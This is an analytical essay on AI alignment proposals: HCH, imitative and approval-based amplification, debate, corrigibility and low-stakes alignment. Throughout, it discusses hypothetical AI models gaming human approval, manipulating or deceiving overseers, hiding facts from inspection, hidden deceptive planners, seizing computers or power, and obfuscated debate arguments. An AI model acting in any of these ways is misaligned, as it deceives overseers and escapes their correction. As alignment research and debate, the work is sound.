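How much each person in the tree may read makes a large difference, and Saunders named the two main versions. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the question and the replies as fits into that time. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed list, and passes everything else along unread. A list of 10⁸ messages would cover two-word phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary, or greyscale images of about six pixels. A list of 10³⁰ would cover phrases of about seven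 words, or images of about 24 pixels.

High bandwidth gives up security, because a person with a day to work can read a long, persuasive argument and pass it on. In return, the tree keeps the common sense that people bring to a problem when they can see most of it. Saunders thought developers could build some version of such a tree with 2018 technology.

Limiting the overseer to low bandwidth removes most of what makes the overseer human. If the list of messages is finite, someone could replace the human with a table of the human's responses to every message. As Saunders points out, anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could do it. People would have to work out explicit rules for reasoning, including about philosophical questions that they now answer by judgement, and the tree would follow those rules.

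Christiano expected such a tree to be more capable than it might seem. He had played a few rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. A tree could follow the same steps in reverse, from pixels to cat, although no person recognises a cat that way.

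According to Saunders, Christiano considered low bandwidth the most promising answer to attacks, but thought it might also be possible to make the final trained model secure even if the overseers are not. Hubinger, by contrast, thought that amplification needs high bandwidth and doubted that the low-bandwidth version could do very much. His argument also fits the high-bandwidth version better, because a table of replies to two-word phrases is not much like a bunch of humans. The high-bandwidth version keeps the good sense of people who can see what they are working on, but it also keeps their openness to persuasion.

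### Corrigibility as the property to preserve

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano wrote that he should have argued that each step of the induction preserves corrigibility, not benignity. Amplification may shift the combined agent's values a little in every round. If the induction has to preserve benignity, every shift is a loss, and the losses may add up. A corrigible agent keeps trying to correct the shift unless the shift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. This also makes it reasonable to treat an agent as either good or bad with some probability, as the voting calculations do.

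Christiano considers corrigibility the more demanding property. An AI that effectively optimised a person's long-term values might temporarily take power from them to grow faster or keep them safe, so it would be aligned but not corrigible. An AI that imitated someone pursuing their own interests would not be corrigible either. The instructions for HCH therefore have to ask people to work for the user, and people have to follow those instructions.

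The change does not remove the exemption for honest mistakes. A commenter argued that a corrigible assistant must know which decisions are important enough to bring to its user, and so must see the world much as the user does, just as a new chief executive needs to share the founder's sense of what matters in the company. Christiano replied that an assistant who overlooks a decision's moral importance might destroy a great deal of value, but that this is not incorrigible behaviour. By "corrigible" he meant helping as well as one can, with no fixed standard for how good the help must be.

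Dai applied the translation example to corrigibility. If low-bandwidth overseers lose the ability to translate French because none of them sees a whole sentence, they may also lose the skills people use to help each other, such as noticing that a request is ambiguous or gradually learning what someone wants. Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. He hoped that, before anyone built very powerful AI, experiments would show in detail how complex tasks divide and where the divisions make a system incorrigible.

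Some people also doubt that corrigibility is desirable. A reader asked whether it would prevent AIs from making binding agreements with each other, since a user who stays in control can always order an AI to break them. Christiano replied that making commitments and delegating work to an AI are separate problems. He often imagined an AI that enforces a treaty and answers to some kind of court, though he admitted that someone would still have to design the court. The dispute continues in 2026 posts that link to *Corrigibility*, including *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (March) and *Against Corrigibility* (June).

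### Programs that nobody in the tree understands

Hubinger's main example of a careful instruction is a ban on running arbitrary Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that can carry out any program by following a list of rules. People can follow such rules with pencil and paper, so a large enough tree could run any program, including an AI with its own goals.

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, argued that goodness doesn't pass from the people to the program. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who knows only English produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, that the room can understand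 Chinese when the person does not, and that the person then has no influence over its replies.

Christiano had described a tree of people who each live for a single day and connect one another's calls, with nobody seeing the whole process. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how it could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus, if each person starts the day knowing only arithmetic and ends it knowing algebra. The only way he could see was for them to operate a program they don't understand, and people who don't understand an invention cannot tell whether the tree is using it for good or ill.

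Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures in a system. He wanted to start with agents free of these pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. A commenter objected that such pressure obviously exists, since even ordinary people who work for others have their own goals. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he did not claim to have achieved it.

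Another commenter thought the result depends on how long each person works. A hundred thousand scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could probably match one scientist who thinks for a year, because a newcomer could learn the main results in a day or two and then add to them. The commenter doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could do the same without becoming "human transistors". Christiano replied that people can also divide up the knowledge. One person can be responsible for condition A and another for condition B, while a third reasons about the theory that satisfies both.

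He conceded that some human discoveries come in a flash of insight that nobody can divide. A tree could replace the insight with a brute-force search, generating a huge number of proposals and checking each one. But such a search is itself a powerful optimiser, and it may find a proposal that passes mainly because it fools the checkers. Yudkowsky similarly expected that if the tree ran a process far cleverer than its members to search for whatever they would approve of, the process would manipulate them, because people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that amplification works only if it can increase capability without this kind of optimisation. He thought they really disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work, and proposed to settle that by experiment.

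Hubinger's instructions would forbid both the programs and the searches. Critics answered that a tree, at least a low-bandwidth one, might then be unable to do anything complex. Hubinger replied that this would make HCH uncompetitive, meaning less useful or more expensive than other systems, but not unaligned. Dai pointed out that by this standard anyone can make HCH aligned by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so the claim means little unless it specifies some level of usefulness. Hubinger accepted the point and restated his view to say that an HCH made of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

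Saunders thought that writing the instructions might be a large part of the work, because they would have to rule out every search for text that wins approval while leaving the tree capable of difficult tasks. He suspected that this could require significant further alignment research. He agreed that a solution without such a search was more likely to be safe, but he worried that many problems might have no such solution.

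Whether this failure is benign depends on whose intentions count. The people who carry out the program don't know what it does and mean no harm, much like Christiano's assistant who builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. But that assistant and the AI it builds are separate systems. In HCH, the program's output is the tree's output, so if the program is competently pursuing its own goal, the tree is too. Hubinger's case therefore depends on the instructions working.

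### Behaviour that no member would choose

A commenter told Hubinger that human society is also a bunch of humans and often does things no single intelligent person would decide to do. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, developed this worry in 2022 when he criticized schemes that rely on dividing problems among many people or models.

Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know some claim X, adding an argument for it. If the argument is catchy, the next person passes it up, whether or not X is true. Anyone who receives two such messages has to choose between them, and tends to choose the catchier one. If one reply in 10,000 were such a message, a tree of 1.1 billion people would produce about 110,000 of them. The one that reached the top might be extremely persuasive, even though everyone was honest and nobody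 set out to write propaganda. Wentworth concluded that this selection matters more than people's intentions.

Dai thought Wentworth was relying too much on the record of human institutions. Economists attribute many of the failures of firms and markets to their members wanting different things, while the members of HCH can all be copies of one person. HCH also has unlimited free labour, so it can use as many coordinators as it needs. Wentworth replied that even organisations whose members share a goal find it hard to work out who contributed what. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where almost nobody was trying to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

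Another commenter supported Wentworth with an example from the pandemic. The members of a shared house trusted each other completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, which saved most of that time. The price helped because nobody could easily see what an activity was worth to someone else. Dai granted this but said it did not explain why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough. He was sceptical about HCH himself and thought only that Wentworth was too confident.

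Wentworth also doubted that people can divide most problems. He agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide some work well. But a scheme that relies on division for everything has to divide every sub-problem, and one that cannot be divided can ruin the result. Others answered that companies regularly accomplish things that no individual could. This part of his criticism mostly concerns competence, because a tree that cannot divide a problem gives a poor answer, and that failure is benign unless the tree uses blind search instead.

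The spread of catchy messages is harder to classify as benign or malign. Nobody in the tree has bad intentions, yet the errors systematically favour whatever people like to repeat. Christiano had already listed this as one of two ways a group of corrigible people may fail to be corrigible. He feared that some of the patterns that spread through a group might become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", meaning agents that plan for their own ends. That failure would plainly be malign. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably solve the problem, because they apply to groups as well as individuals, but he found it confusing and said researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

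The other way is accidental optimisation. Suppose the council's overseer asks one person what the residents want and receives a summary based on how often they complain. She then asks a second person which plan is best according to that summary. Both questions seem harmless, and both people answer honestly. But together they have built the system that disconnects the complaints line, without anyone slipping up, being corrupt or running a strange program.

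Telling people to be sensible doesn't prevent this, as Christiano acknowledged, because each step already looks sensible. The overseer has to know which kinds of optimisation make a system resist correction, and avoid sub-questions that introduce them. A reader of Saunders's post asked what the overseer should do instead, since anyone who tries to help seems to be maximising something. Another reader suggested hard limits on a system's actions. Christiano thought that a sufficiently paranoid person might get by today, but he expected the scheme to go well only if researchers made progress on the theory of corrigibility. Without that progress, nobody knows exactly what Hubinger's careful instructions should say.

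## Imitative amplification compared with approval-based amplification and debate

In January 2020, Hubinger argued that imitative amplification has a stronger case than approval-based amplification or debate because researchers at least know what its optimum is. That optimum is HCH, a tree of people, so one can reason about the people and the messages they exchange. He did not think anyone could say as much about the perfect version of either alternative. Nobody has shown that HCH is aligned, but his argument did not depend on proof that it is.

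### The optimum of approval-based amplification

One might expect a model trained for approval to end up giving HCH's favourite answer. This is the answer a that maximises R(a; Q, HCH), where R(a; Q, X) is the rating that a human gives to answer a on question Q while consulting X. All of the rater's helpers would then be people, and only the top-level answer would be chosen for its appeal to the rater.

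Training doesn't lead there, because the rater's helpers are earlier versions of the model. If Mₙ is the model after n rounds, then

Mₙ₊₁(Q) = the answer a that maximises R(a; Q, Mₙ).

The same holds for every earlier round, which produces the tree of alternating people and models that Hubinger described.

Suppose the newest model recommends bus plan B and supports it with a forecast of passenger numbers. The overseer doubts the forecast, so she asks the previous model whether such forecasts are usually reliable. The previous model gives the reply that an earlier overseer would have rated most highly, perhaps a confident and well-written yes. That overseer would have checked the reply with a still older model, so each check relies on another answer that training selected for approval.

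This can go wrong even if the models don't collude. At the optimum, the newest model gives whichever answer scores best, given the replies that the overseer will receive. If the previous model wrongly classifies a certain kind of forecast as reliable, the best-rated recommendation may rely on such a forecast.

Hubinger thought it extremely likely that models could game human approval, since people already game each other's approval all the time. He added that developers would notice some bad ideas because they would soon prove useless, but an idea whose faults take years to appear could keep its high rating throughout training. Approval training also rewards a model for fooling the same overseer whom developers rely on to inspect it, so the model may learn to hide facts or become harder to understand internally. Hubinger allowed that approval training could instead make inspection easier,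 if a model trained to be helpful gave the overseer better information.

By Christiano's definitions, gaming is a malign failure, because a model that picks an answer for its persuasiveness competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Its errors systematically favour whatever people are inclined to believe, unlike those of the person in HCH who forgets the new school.

### Fixing the standard before the answer arrives

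Approval-based amplification might lead back to HCH if the overseer wrote her own answer first and then rated the model's answer by how close it came to hers. Hubinger mentioned this possibility but doubted it would prevent gaming, because the overseer still has to read the model's answer before she rates it. An overseer who has written "plan A" might read a persuasive case for plan B and decide that it was more or less what she meant. If a program compared the two answers instead, the scheme would be imitation.

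Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends a related way of using approval, drawing on a contrast Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that seeks the highest possible rating from a person has a reason to deceive or brainwash her, because she might then rate it highly. An agent that evaluates each plan by what she thinks of it now has no such reason, because she would object to a plan to brainwash her. Approval-based amplification seems to resemble the first agent, at least for manipulation that works while she reads, because she gives her rating after reading.

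Byrnes finds the second arrangement in human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he is inclined to drop the plan. Byrnes concludes that a capable mind can work this way, and that an AI might too.

There are two obstacles, both of which Demski had raised. First, an AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for her, and the substitute's judgements may differ from hers. Second, if the AI is inventing new technology, she will not understand many of its ideas, and neither will a substitute that learned from her.

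Christiano intended amplification to help with both problems. Byrnes rejects it because he doesn't think it could produce sufficiently powerful AI, but he says he has no plan for solving either problem. In the discussion, a reader asked what would correct an imagined approver whose judgements had drifted from what is good. Without such a correction, using an imagined approver protects the real overseer from manipulation but leaves the AI free to find plans that the imagined one overrates.

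### Optimal play in debate

Debate is supposed to prevent gaming by giving each model an opponent that will expose its bad arguments. Hubinger wasn't convinced, because a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one. It may be more rhetorically powerful, or it may offer fewer points to attack. For example, a false case that rests on one vivid story gives the opponent one point to attack, while an honest case for plan B might have 12. If the opponent has an independent 5 percent chance of making each of the 12 look doubtful, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

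At the optimum, the first debater defends whichever position is most likely to win, so it gives honest answers only if honesty is the best strategy. Hubinger considers this a very open question that depends on the subject, the judges and the length of the debate, among other things.

Hubinger's more basic objection was that nobody knows what optimal play in debate looks like. To trust debate, researchers would have to understand superhuman players who can show a person any string of characters they like. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020), he said that debate should converge on something like what the judge believes after hearing all the arguments. People might reach the right conclusions, or some false argument might persuade them so thoroughly that no reply could change their minds. He called debate's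 outer alignment "at least more questionable" than that of amplification.

Christiano saw less difference between debate and approval-based amplification. In his usual version of the latter, the model offers two answers and a person picks the better one after asking sub-questions, which is much like judging a debate. The methods differ mainly in how training rewards the replies to the sub-questions. Amplification rewards each reply as if its question had been the original one, while debate rewards a reply for helping one side win. Christiano thought debate's main advantage was that a debater could steer the discussion toward an error deep in the tree that amplification might never visit in training. He and Irving expected that either both methods would work or neither would.

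### What theorists can prove about debate

Later theory has partly answered Hubinger's objection. It has focused on recursive debate, in which a debater divides a claim into sub-claims and the two sides argue about one of them. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose in debate experiments in 2020.

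Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. An opponent who has to challenge one of them will pick the false one only 1 percent of the time. A 2024 design avoided the problem by removing recursion, but its debaters had to write out their whole argument in a form that people can check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion and give the two debaters different jobs:

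1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim.

If neither Alice nor Bob can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the example, he can give every sub-claim a probability of 99 percent. Since one in 100 is false, Alice cannot expect to gain by challenging any of these probabilities unless she can tell which sub-claim is false, so her obfuscation no longer helps her.

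Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator, but only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

A chain of 100 steps that all have to be true is unstable. If the probability of each step falls from 100 to 99 percent, the probability of the conclusion can fall to zero, because it may be certain that one of the steps is false. If the conclusion instead holds as long as no more than ten of 100 tests fail, and each test passes with 99 percent probability, one test fails on average. The chance of 11 or more failures is then at most 1 in 11, so the probability of the conclusion is still at least 10 in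 11.

A prover who has only an unstable argument for a true conclusion will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and because they think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many vague judgements. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by considering the probability of each sub-claim separately instead of using conditional probabilities.

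These results show that researchers can prove something about good play without predicting every move. The results cover only questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a person's judgements could help to check. They also treat those judgements as the standard of truth. If people consistently misjudge some simple question, a debate that ends on that question will reward the wrong answer, much as imitation reproduces the overseer's mistakes. The guarantee also allows wrong answers to a few questions, whereas Hubinger's definition covers every input.

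### Verdicts under the two definitions

The table assumes that at least one of the mistakes people make in each scheme is seriously harmful.

| Scheme | Optimum | If every harmful failure counts | If only malign failures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | HCH, a tree of people | Fails, because people make mistakes | Passes if careful instructions keep the people from corrupting each other or running dangerous programs and searches |
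| Approval-based amplification | People alternating with models that maximise approval | Fails, because people approve of some wrong answers | Fails if models can game approval, as Hubinger expects |
| Debate | Whatever play is most likely to win | Fails, because judges have blind spots | Undecided, because honesty is known to win only under certain conditions |

All three schemes get the same verdict under the broad definition, so only the narrow one can help a developer choose between them. The narrow definition favours the scheme Hubinger was defending, and he acknowledged that his argument needed this definition, so a critic might suspect that he chose it to get the result.

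The history counts against that suspicion. Christiano published the narrow definition in 2018 and defended it as a way to separate urgent problems from less urgent ones. He had a stake in amplification generally, but not in imitation over approval, and he later came to prefer approval. The definition also captures a difference that matters to developers whatever they call it. Better optimisation leads to more persuasive errors in an approval-trained model, while it only brings an imitator closer to what the people would have said.

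But the narrow definition alone does not produce the ranking. Imitative amplification passes only if the instructions work, and nobody has written them yet. Whether debate passes is undecided because researchers can't yet analyse it well enough, and a scheme is not safer just because its optimum is easier to describe. The broad definition also doesn't have to be pass or fail. A developer could compare how much harm each scheme's optimum would do and choose the least harmful, though nobody can reliably estimate that harm for a tree of a billion people, let alone for superhuman debaters.

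### Searching for approval inside HCH

William Saunders had already argued that the two kinds of amplification have much the same optimum. Under his forum name, William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, compared two ways of training a model on a question. In each, an amplified overseer rates possible answers:

- In the version he called imitation, a procedure samples many possible answers, the overseer rates each one, and developers train the model to give the answer with the highest rating.
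- In the approval version, the model proposes an answer, the overseer rates it, and training makes that answer more or less likely according to the rating.

With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both versions produce the answer that the overseer rates highest.

Shah and Dai objected that both versions were approval-based, and Hubinger classed them the same way. Shah said that to imitate the overseer, developers would ask her the question, record her answer and train the model on it. Dai pointed out that the overseer might consider only a few answers for safety, in which case a model imitating her should be equally cautious.

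William_S replied that he meant an overseer who is free to do anything, including search through every possible answer for the one that scores best. No single person could do this, because 26 letters and a space can make about 10¹⁴³ different answers of 100 characters. But HCH has no fixed size, and if each person asks ten sub-questions, a tree with 144 levels below the root has enough people at the bottom to read every answer. The person at the root could then give the winning answer, and a perfect imitator would give it too. The optimum of the imitation loss would therefore be an answer selected for approval, even though approval is not a term in that loss.

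On this view, the instructions given to the people being imitated protect imitation from gaming. If those people obey a ban on such searches, a perfect copy of them will too. Banning raters from such searches would not have the same effect in an approval scheme, because training itself performs the search.

Saunders pointed out, however, that developers can restrict approval schemes in other ways. Automatic checks could discard every answer outside a class known to be safe. In a debate, each move could be limited to a phrase from a library that people wrote in advance or a direct quotation from something a person wrote. A sceptical judge could quickly reject whatever he didn't understand, and a model trained to imitate him could reject anything unlike its training data. These limits narrow the search, though a library of 10,000 phrases still allows 10⁴⁰ possible debates of ten moves. They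 also address part of Hubinger's worry, that a debater could show the judge whatever string of characters it liked.

A fair comparison would therefore include the restrictions on all three schemes, but the table includes only those on imitation. Saunders still wanted to use imitation as much as possible and approval only when necessary. He expected to need approval often, for example when people need a better way to divide a question than any they know.

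Dai raised a related problem with long training. Suppose one in a million of the model's proposed answers is wrong but fools the overseer. If training samples ten million answers, the chance that none of them is of this kind is about 0.005 percent. Once such an answer is sampled, its high rating makes the model more likely to give it again. Saunders agreed, and thought the problem affected both of his versions. He hoped that the overseer could examine later samples more thoroughly, or reject many good answers to be sure of excluding the bad ones, but said both ideas still needed working out.

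Dai suggested quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the best-rated answers instead of always taking the top one. If one in a million ordinary answers fools the overseer, at most one in 10,000 of the best-rated 1 percent does. This limits the gaming but gives up some of the benefit of a thorough search.

### Why Christiano and Ought turned to approval

Christiano and Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on dividing questions among people, had already moved from imitative to approval-based amplification by the time Hubinger made his case for imitation. Dai explained their reasons in a reply to Hubinger, based mostly on an email conversation that Dai and Hubinger had with Christiano and Saunders in September 2019.

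One reason was practical. Saunders said experiments with people were easier with approval-based amplification, because of the size of the trees and because the experimenters could use experts who knew the whole tree. He, and presumably Christiano, also thought approval-based amplification could be outer aligned. Dai did not have a good understanding of why, and Saunders had yet to give a fuller argument.

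Christiano's main concern was that the overseer, who becomes more capable with each round of amplification, may eventually do things that no model of the kind being trained can reproduce. The model could then only approximate what she does, and a poor approximation of excellent work can be useless. Christiano gave the example of a robot trained to imitate how an expert moves when picking up a glass. If the robot's movements only roughly match the expert's, there is no particular reason to expect it to pick up the glass.

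He thought exact imitation was usually much harder than the task itself, and that in amplification a model would never have the capacity for it. Approval avoids this problem because a robot can earn a high rating by picking up the glass in its own way. To keep using imitation, developers would need a measure of closeness that gives the most weight to the differences that matter. If the drug program copies the sentence "Do not give this drug to children under five" but leaves out "not", it gets eight of nine words right but reverses the warning.

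Dai suggested that the overseer could learn to simplify her work, as a teacher does for a child. She might gradually make her answers more difficult, then go back and try another approach whenever the model stopped improving. He did not get a reply.

Christiano invented the narrow definition, and his move to approval-based amplification shows that someone can accept that definition while judging schemes mainly by what happens before they reach their optimum. The move doesn't show that the optimum of approval-based amplification is aligned.

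### Imperfect copies

Any model that developers train will differ somewhat from HCH, and those differences may not be benign even if all of HCH's mistakes are. The loss measures how often a model departs from HCH, but not why. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the copy of HCH that sabotaged one correct answer had a loss of only 1 percent, the same as a model that made one random slip would have had.

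Hubinger ran into the same difficulty when he considered training a model for some other reward while keeping it within a fixed distance of HCH. Whether that would be safe depends on how developers measure distance and on whether HCH remains aligned after small changes.

Yudkowsky pressed the point in a discussion with Hubinger in 2021. A commenter called Edouard had illustrated the hope behind imitation with a trustworthy man named Bob. If developers could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, he would have a million years to solve the alignment problem within one year. Since they can't copy a brain, they might train a model to act as Bob would and run that instead.

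Yudkowsky was more worried about the copy of Bob than about whether anyone is trustworthy enough to be Bob, which was the objection Edouard expected. He thought developers would not have a faithful copy until many years after some other AI had destroyed the world, and that the imperfect copies available earlier would kill everyone if they did vast amounts of work, even if their errors were random. A copy that went badly wrong once in a thousand years would do so about a thousand times over a million years of work. Yudkowsky also believed that even a faithful copy would eventually break down if people used it in complicated enough ways, but he expected HCH to fail long before that.

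Hubinger agreed that this was a legitimate objection to simply training an imitator and amplifying it. Such a model would probably have some other objective that happened to produce behaviour like Bob's, and he thought it might not even be safe to train. He still considered an amplified version of the real Bob very likely to be safe. The difficulty was getting a model that was actually trying to imitate the amplified Bob and would do so safely. An agent that wants to imitate Bob as accurately as possible might, for example, try to seize more computers to improve its predictions.

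Hubinger's proposed solution was an agent whose objective concerns only its own outputs, not the state of the world, and whose concept of an output stays the same whatever it learns. Having more computers would not in itself benefit such an agent. Yudkowsky said he was confused by this and asked whether Hubinger was imagining an old chess program with a known objective instead of a modern machine learning system. Hubinger answered that he was describing the kind of model developers should aim for, and that how to train one was a separate problem.

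Whether imitative amplification is aligned depends mostly on inner alignment. Even if HCH is aligned, developers need evidence about what an imitator is trying to do before they can dismiss its remaining errors as benign.

### Whether imitators could cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are much more optimistic about imitation. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Because training pushes an advanced imitator to become indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts this outcome needs a rigorous argument.

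Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an imitator might cause extinction. In most of these, part of the model takes control of the model's behaviour to pursue its own goals. One is Christiano's argument that intelligent beings could mislead a predictor that relies on the universal prior. To match the data so far, those beings would have to pick out our world from all the worlds they might want to influence. Cohen and Hutter argue that the predictor would give more weight to the simpler hypothesis that the data comes directly from such a world, with no beings choosing it.

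Another objection is that a deceptive planner hidden inside the model might imitate people perfectly during training and pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner would contribute nothing except to let that part's answers through, so further training should put the planner's share of the network to better use. They also see little reason for the planner to believe in a world that continues after the current calculation. They acknowledge that the argument about further training depends on the model's architecture and is not conclusive.

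Even if they are right, we can infer little from their conclusion about smaller departures from imitation. A model that takes over the world is obviously not imitating a person, but this is not obvious when a model leaves a "not" out of medical advice or slightly favors one manufacturer's drugs. An imitator could therefore be existentially safe in their sense and still have malign failures.

The argument is also about models that imitate ordinary people. History supports it because billions of people have lived and none has controlled all the others. There is no such record for HCH, whose answers may come from a tree larger than any human organisation. If someone in that tree ran a power-seeking program, a perfect imitator would have to copy the program's power-seeking too.

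## What the narrow definition leaves to be judged separately

If honest mistakes do not count against alignment, a system can be aligned but useless, like Wei Dai's example of an HCH that answers only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted the example, but he preferred to start with actual people and careful instructions rather than fix a level of ability and ask whether an HCH that reaches it is aligned. Nobody knows what strange instructions an HCH might need to reach a given level, so its behavior can't be predicted from that level alone. Hubinger started with the people and instructions instead, so he predicted only that the resulting HCH was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

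This makes the claim definite, because critics can look for ways that particular people and instructions might go wrong. But it gives little assurance that the tree will be both aligned and competitive. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the tree is uncompetitive and a 30 percent chance that it is unaligned. Hubinger's prediction would then be correct, but the chance that the tree is both aligned and competitive would be somewhere between 10 and 40 percent.

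The prediction also depends on developers keeping the instructions. If the tree turned out too weak to be useful, they would have a reason to relax the ban on searches and unfamiliar programs. Someone would then have to argue all over again that the tree is aligned.

Hubinger thought imitative amplification could be competitive. Imitating people's written answers is a language modelling problem, so the scheme benefits from general progress in language models. He expected language, with embedded images and videos, to be rich enough for the first jobs people would want advanced AI to do, such as helping to design its successor. He also thought it was probably fine for a safe method to need a constant factor more resources than competing methods.

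### Four tests

In his May 2020 review of 11 proposals, Hubinger judged ability separately from alignment. He tested each proposal for outer alignment and inner alignment, and added two tests of competitiveness:

- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this training without losing the whole lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for?

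He notes that doing nothing is quite safe but still unacceptable as a proposal. Dai's arithmetic tree has much the same problem, since it could be outer aligned but would certainly fail on performance.

The outer alignment and performance competitiveness of imitative amplification both depend on HCH. Hubinger hoped that developers could control what the people in the HCH tree do, so that all the optimisation comes from those people and none from the selection of catchy messages. The tree's performance depends on whether people can divide the hardest problems. If some problems need a flash of insight that no tree can reproduce, HCH will not solve them. He added that the kind of person who would supply the training data must be able to divide problems well, but an arbitrary untrained person need not.

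The tests for alignment and competitiveness are not independent, because the same set of instructions determines both results. For example, a rule against running unfamiliar programs makes the tree safer but less capable. A developer who reports that one HCH is aligned and another is competitive has therefore not shown that any single HCH is both.

On training competitiveness, Hubinger thought imitating language would probably be efficient enough for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. A team could also lose its lead if its models rarely passed the safety check he attached to the scheme.

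That check is his proposal for inner alignment. Whenever the target of imitation changes, a human working with an earlier version of the model inspects the new one for deception or other catastrophic behaviour, using transparency tools and hostile inputs. This overseer is always at least as strong as the system the model was trained to imitate. But the model may become stronger than that system by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and a deceptive model might fool even a stronger overseer.

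Hubinger therefore suggested checking for a simpler property he called myopia. A myopic model selects each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, regardless of the output's consequences. Developers could also include the overseer's estimate of catastrophic risk in the loss. This might prevent deception from starting, but it might also train the model to pass inspection without being safe.

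An honest mistake during inspection can let a malign model through. Christiano described the task as finding an input, if one exists, on which the new model behaves malignly. A commenter pointed out that an overseer could do this well on average across the models she might inspect and still fail on the one developers actually build.

Christiano answered that she would inspect the current model repeatedly. These inspections would make up about half of the training tasks, so repeated failures on that model would ruin her average. The commenter then asked why it would be enough for most of the models produced during training to be benign, since 99 good models out of 100 still leave a bad one. Christiano replied that developers could freeze a model that seemed sound and inspect it for much longer.

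### A rare disaster under the four tests

Suppose a power station asks the tree how to shut down a reactor. Engineers replaced a valve last month, nobody in the tree knows about it, and the answer causes a disaster. The people were trying to help, so the error is not an outer alignment failure as Hubinger had defined it. The model copied them faithfully, so it is not an inner alignment failure either.

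The inspection for catastrophic behaviour may miss this case, because the overseer consults an earlier version of the same system and may not know about the valve either. Hubinger also assumes that a perfect imitator of HCH could convince such an overseer that it is not catastrophic. That assumption fails if the overseer can see that one of HCH's answers would be disastrous, since a model could not then both copy the answer and satisfy her.

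The training test covers only cost, so performance competitiveness has to be judged separately. Suppose the system does a million tasks worth £100 each but makes one mistake that costs £1 billion. It has done £100 million of useful work and caused ten times as much damage. A tester who sampled 1,000 tasks would have a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no such mistake. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need to see about three million tasks in a row without such a mistake.

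Hubinger suggested that developers could give important questions more weight in the imitation loss, which perfect imitation would still minimize. The model would then copy the overseer more carefully on questions about a reactor, but she would not learn about the valve from this change.

The review states as a general aim that the system should not result in catastrophe, so Hubinger had some concern for such errors, but none of the four tests is designed to find them. His later term, capability robustness, comes closer to covering them, but a system can perform well overall and still get a critical answer wrong.

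### Low and high stakes

How much a rare error matters depends on how much damage one decision can do. *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people before retraining changes their behaviour.

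He gives a formal version with three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes. ρ is the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, if an aligned system makes all the later decisions. k is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data affects the model. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of the order of

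ρk√T.

If we start with an aligned system that makes every decision and replace its choices with the model's one at a time, each replacement lowers the expected value by some amount, and these amounts add up to the total shortfall. So if developers could score each decision perfectly, training the model to score well would reduce the total.

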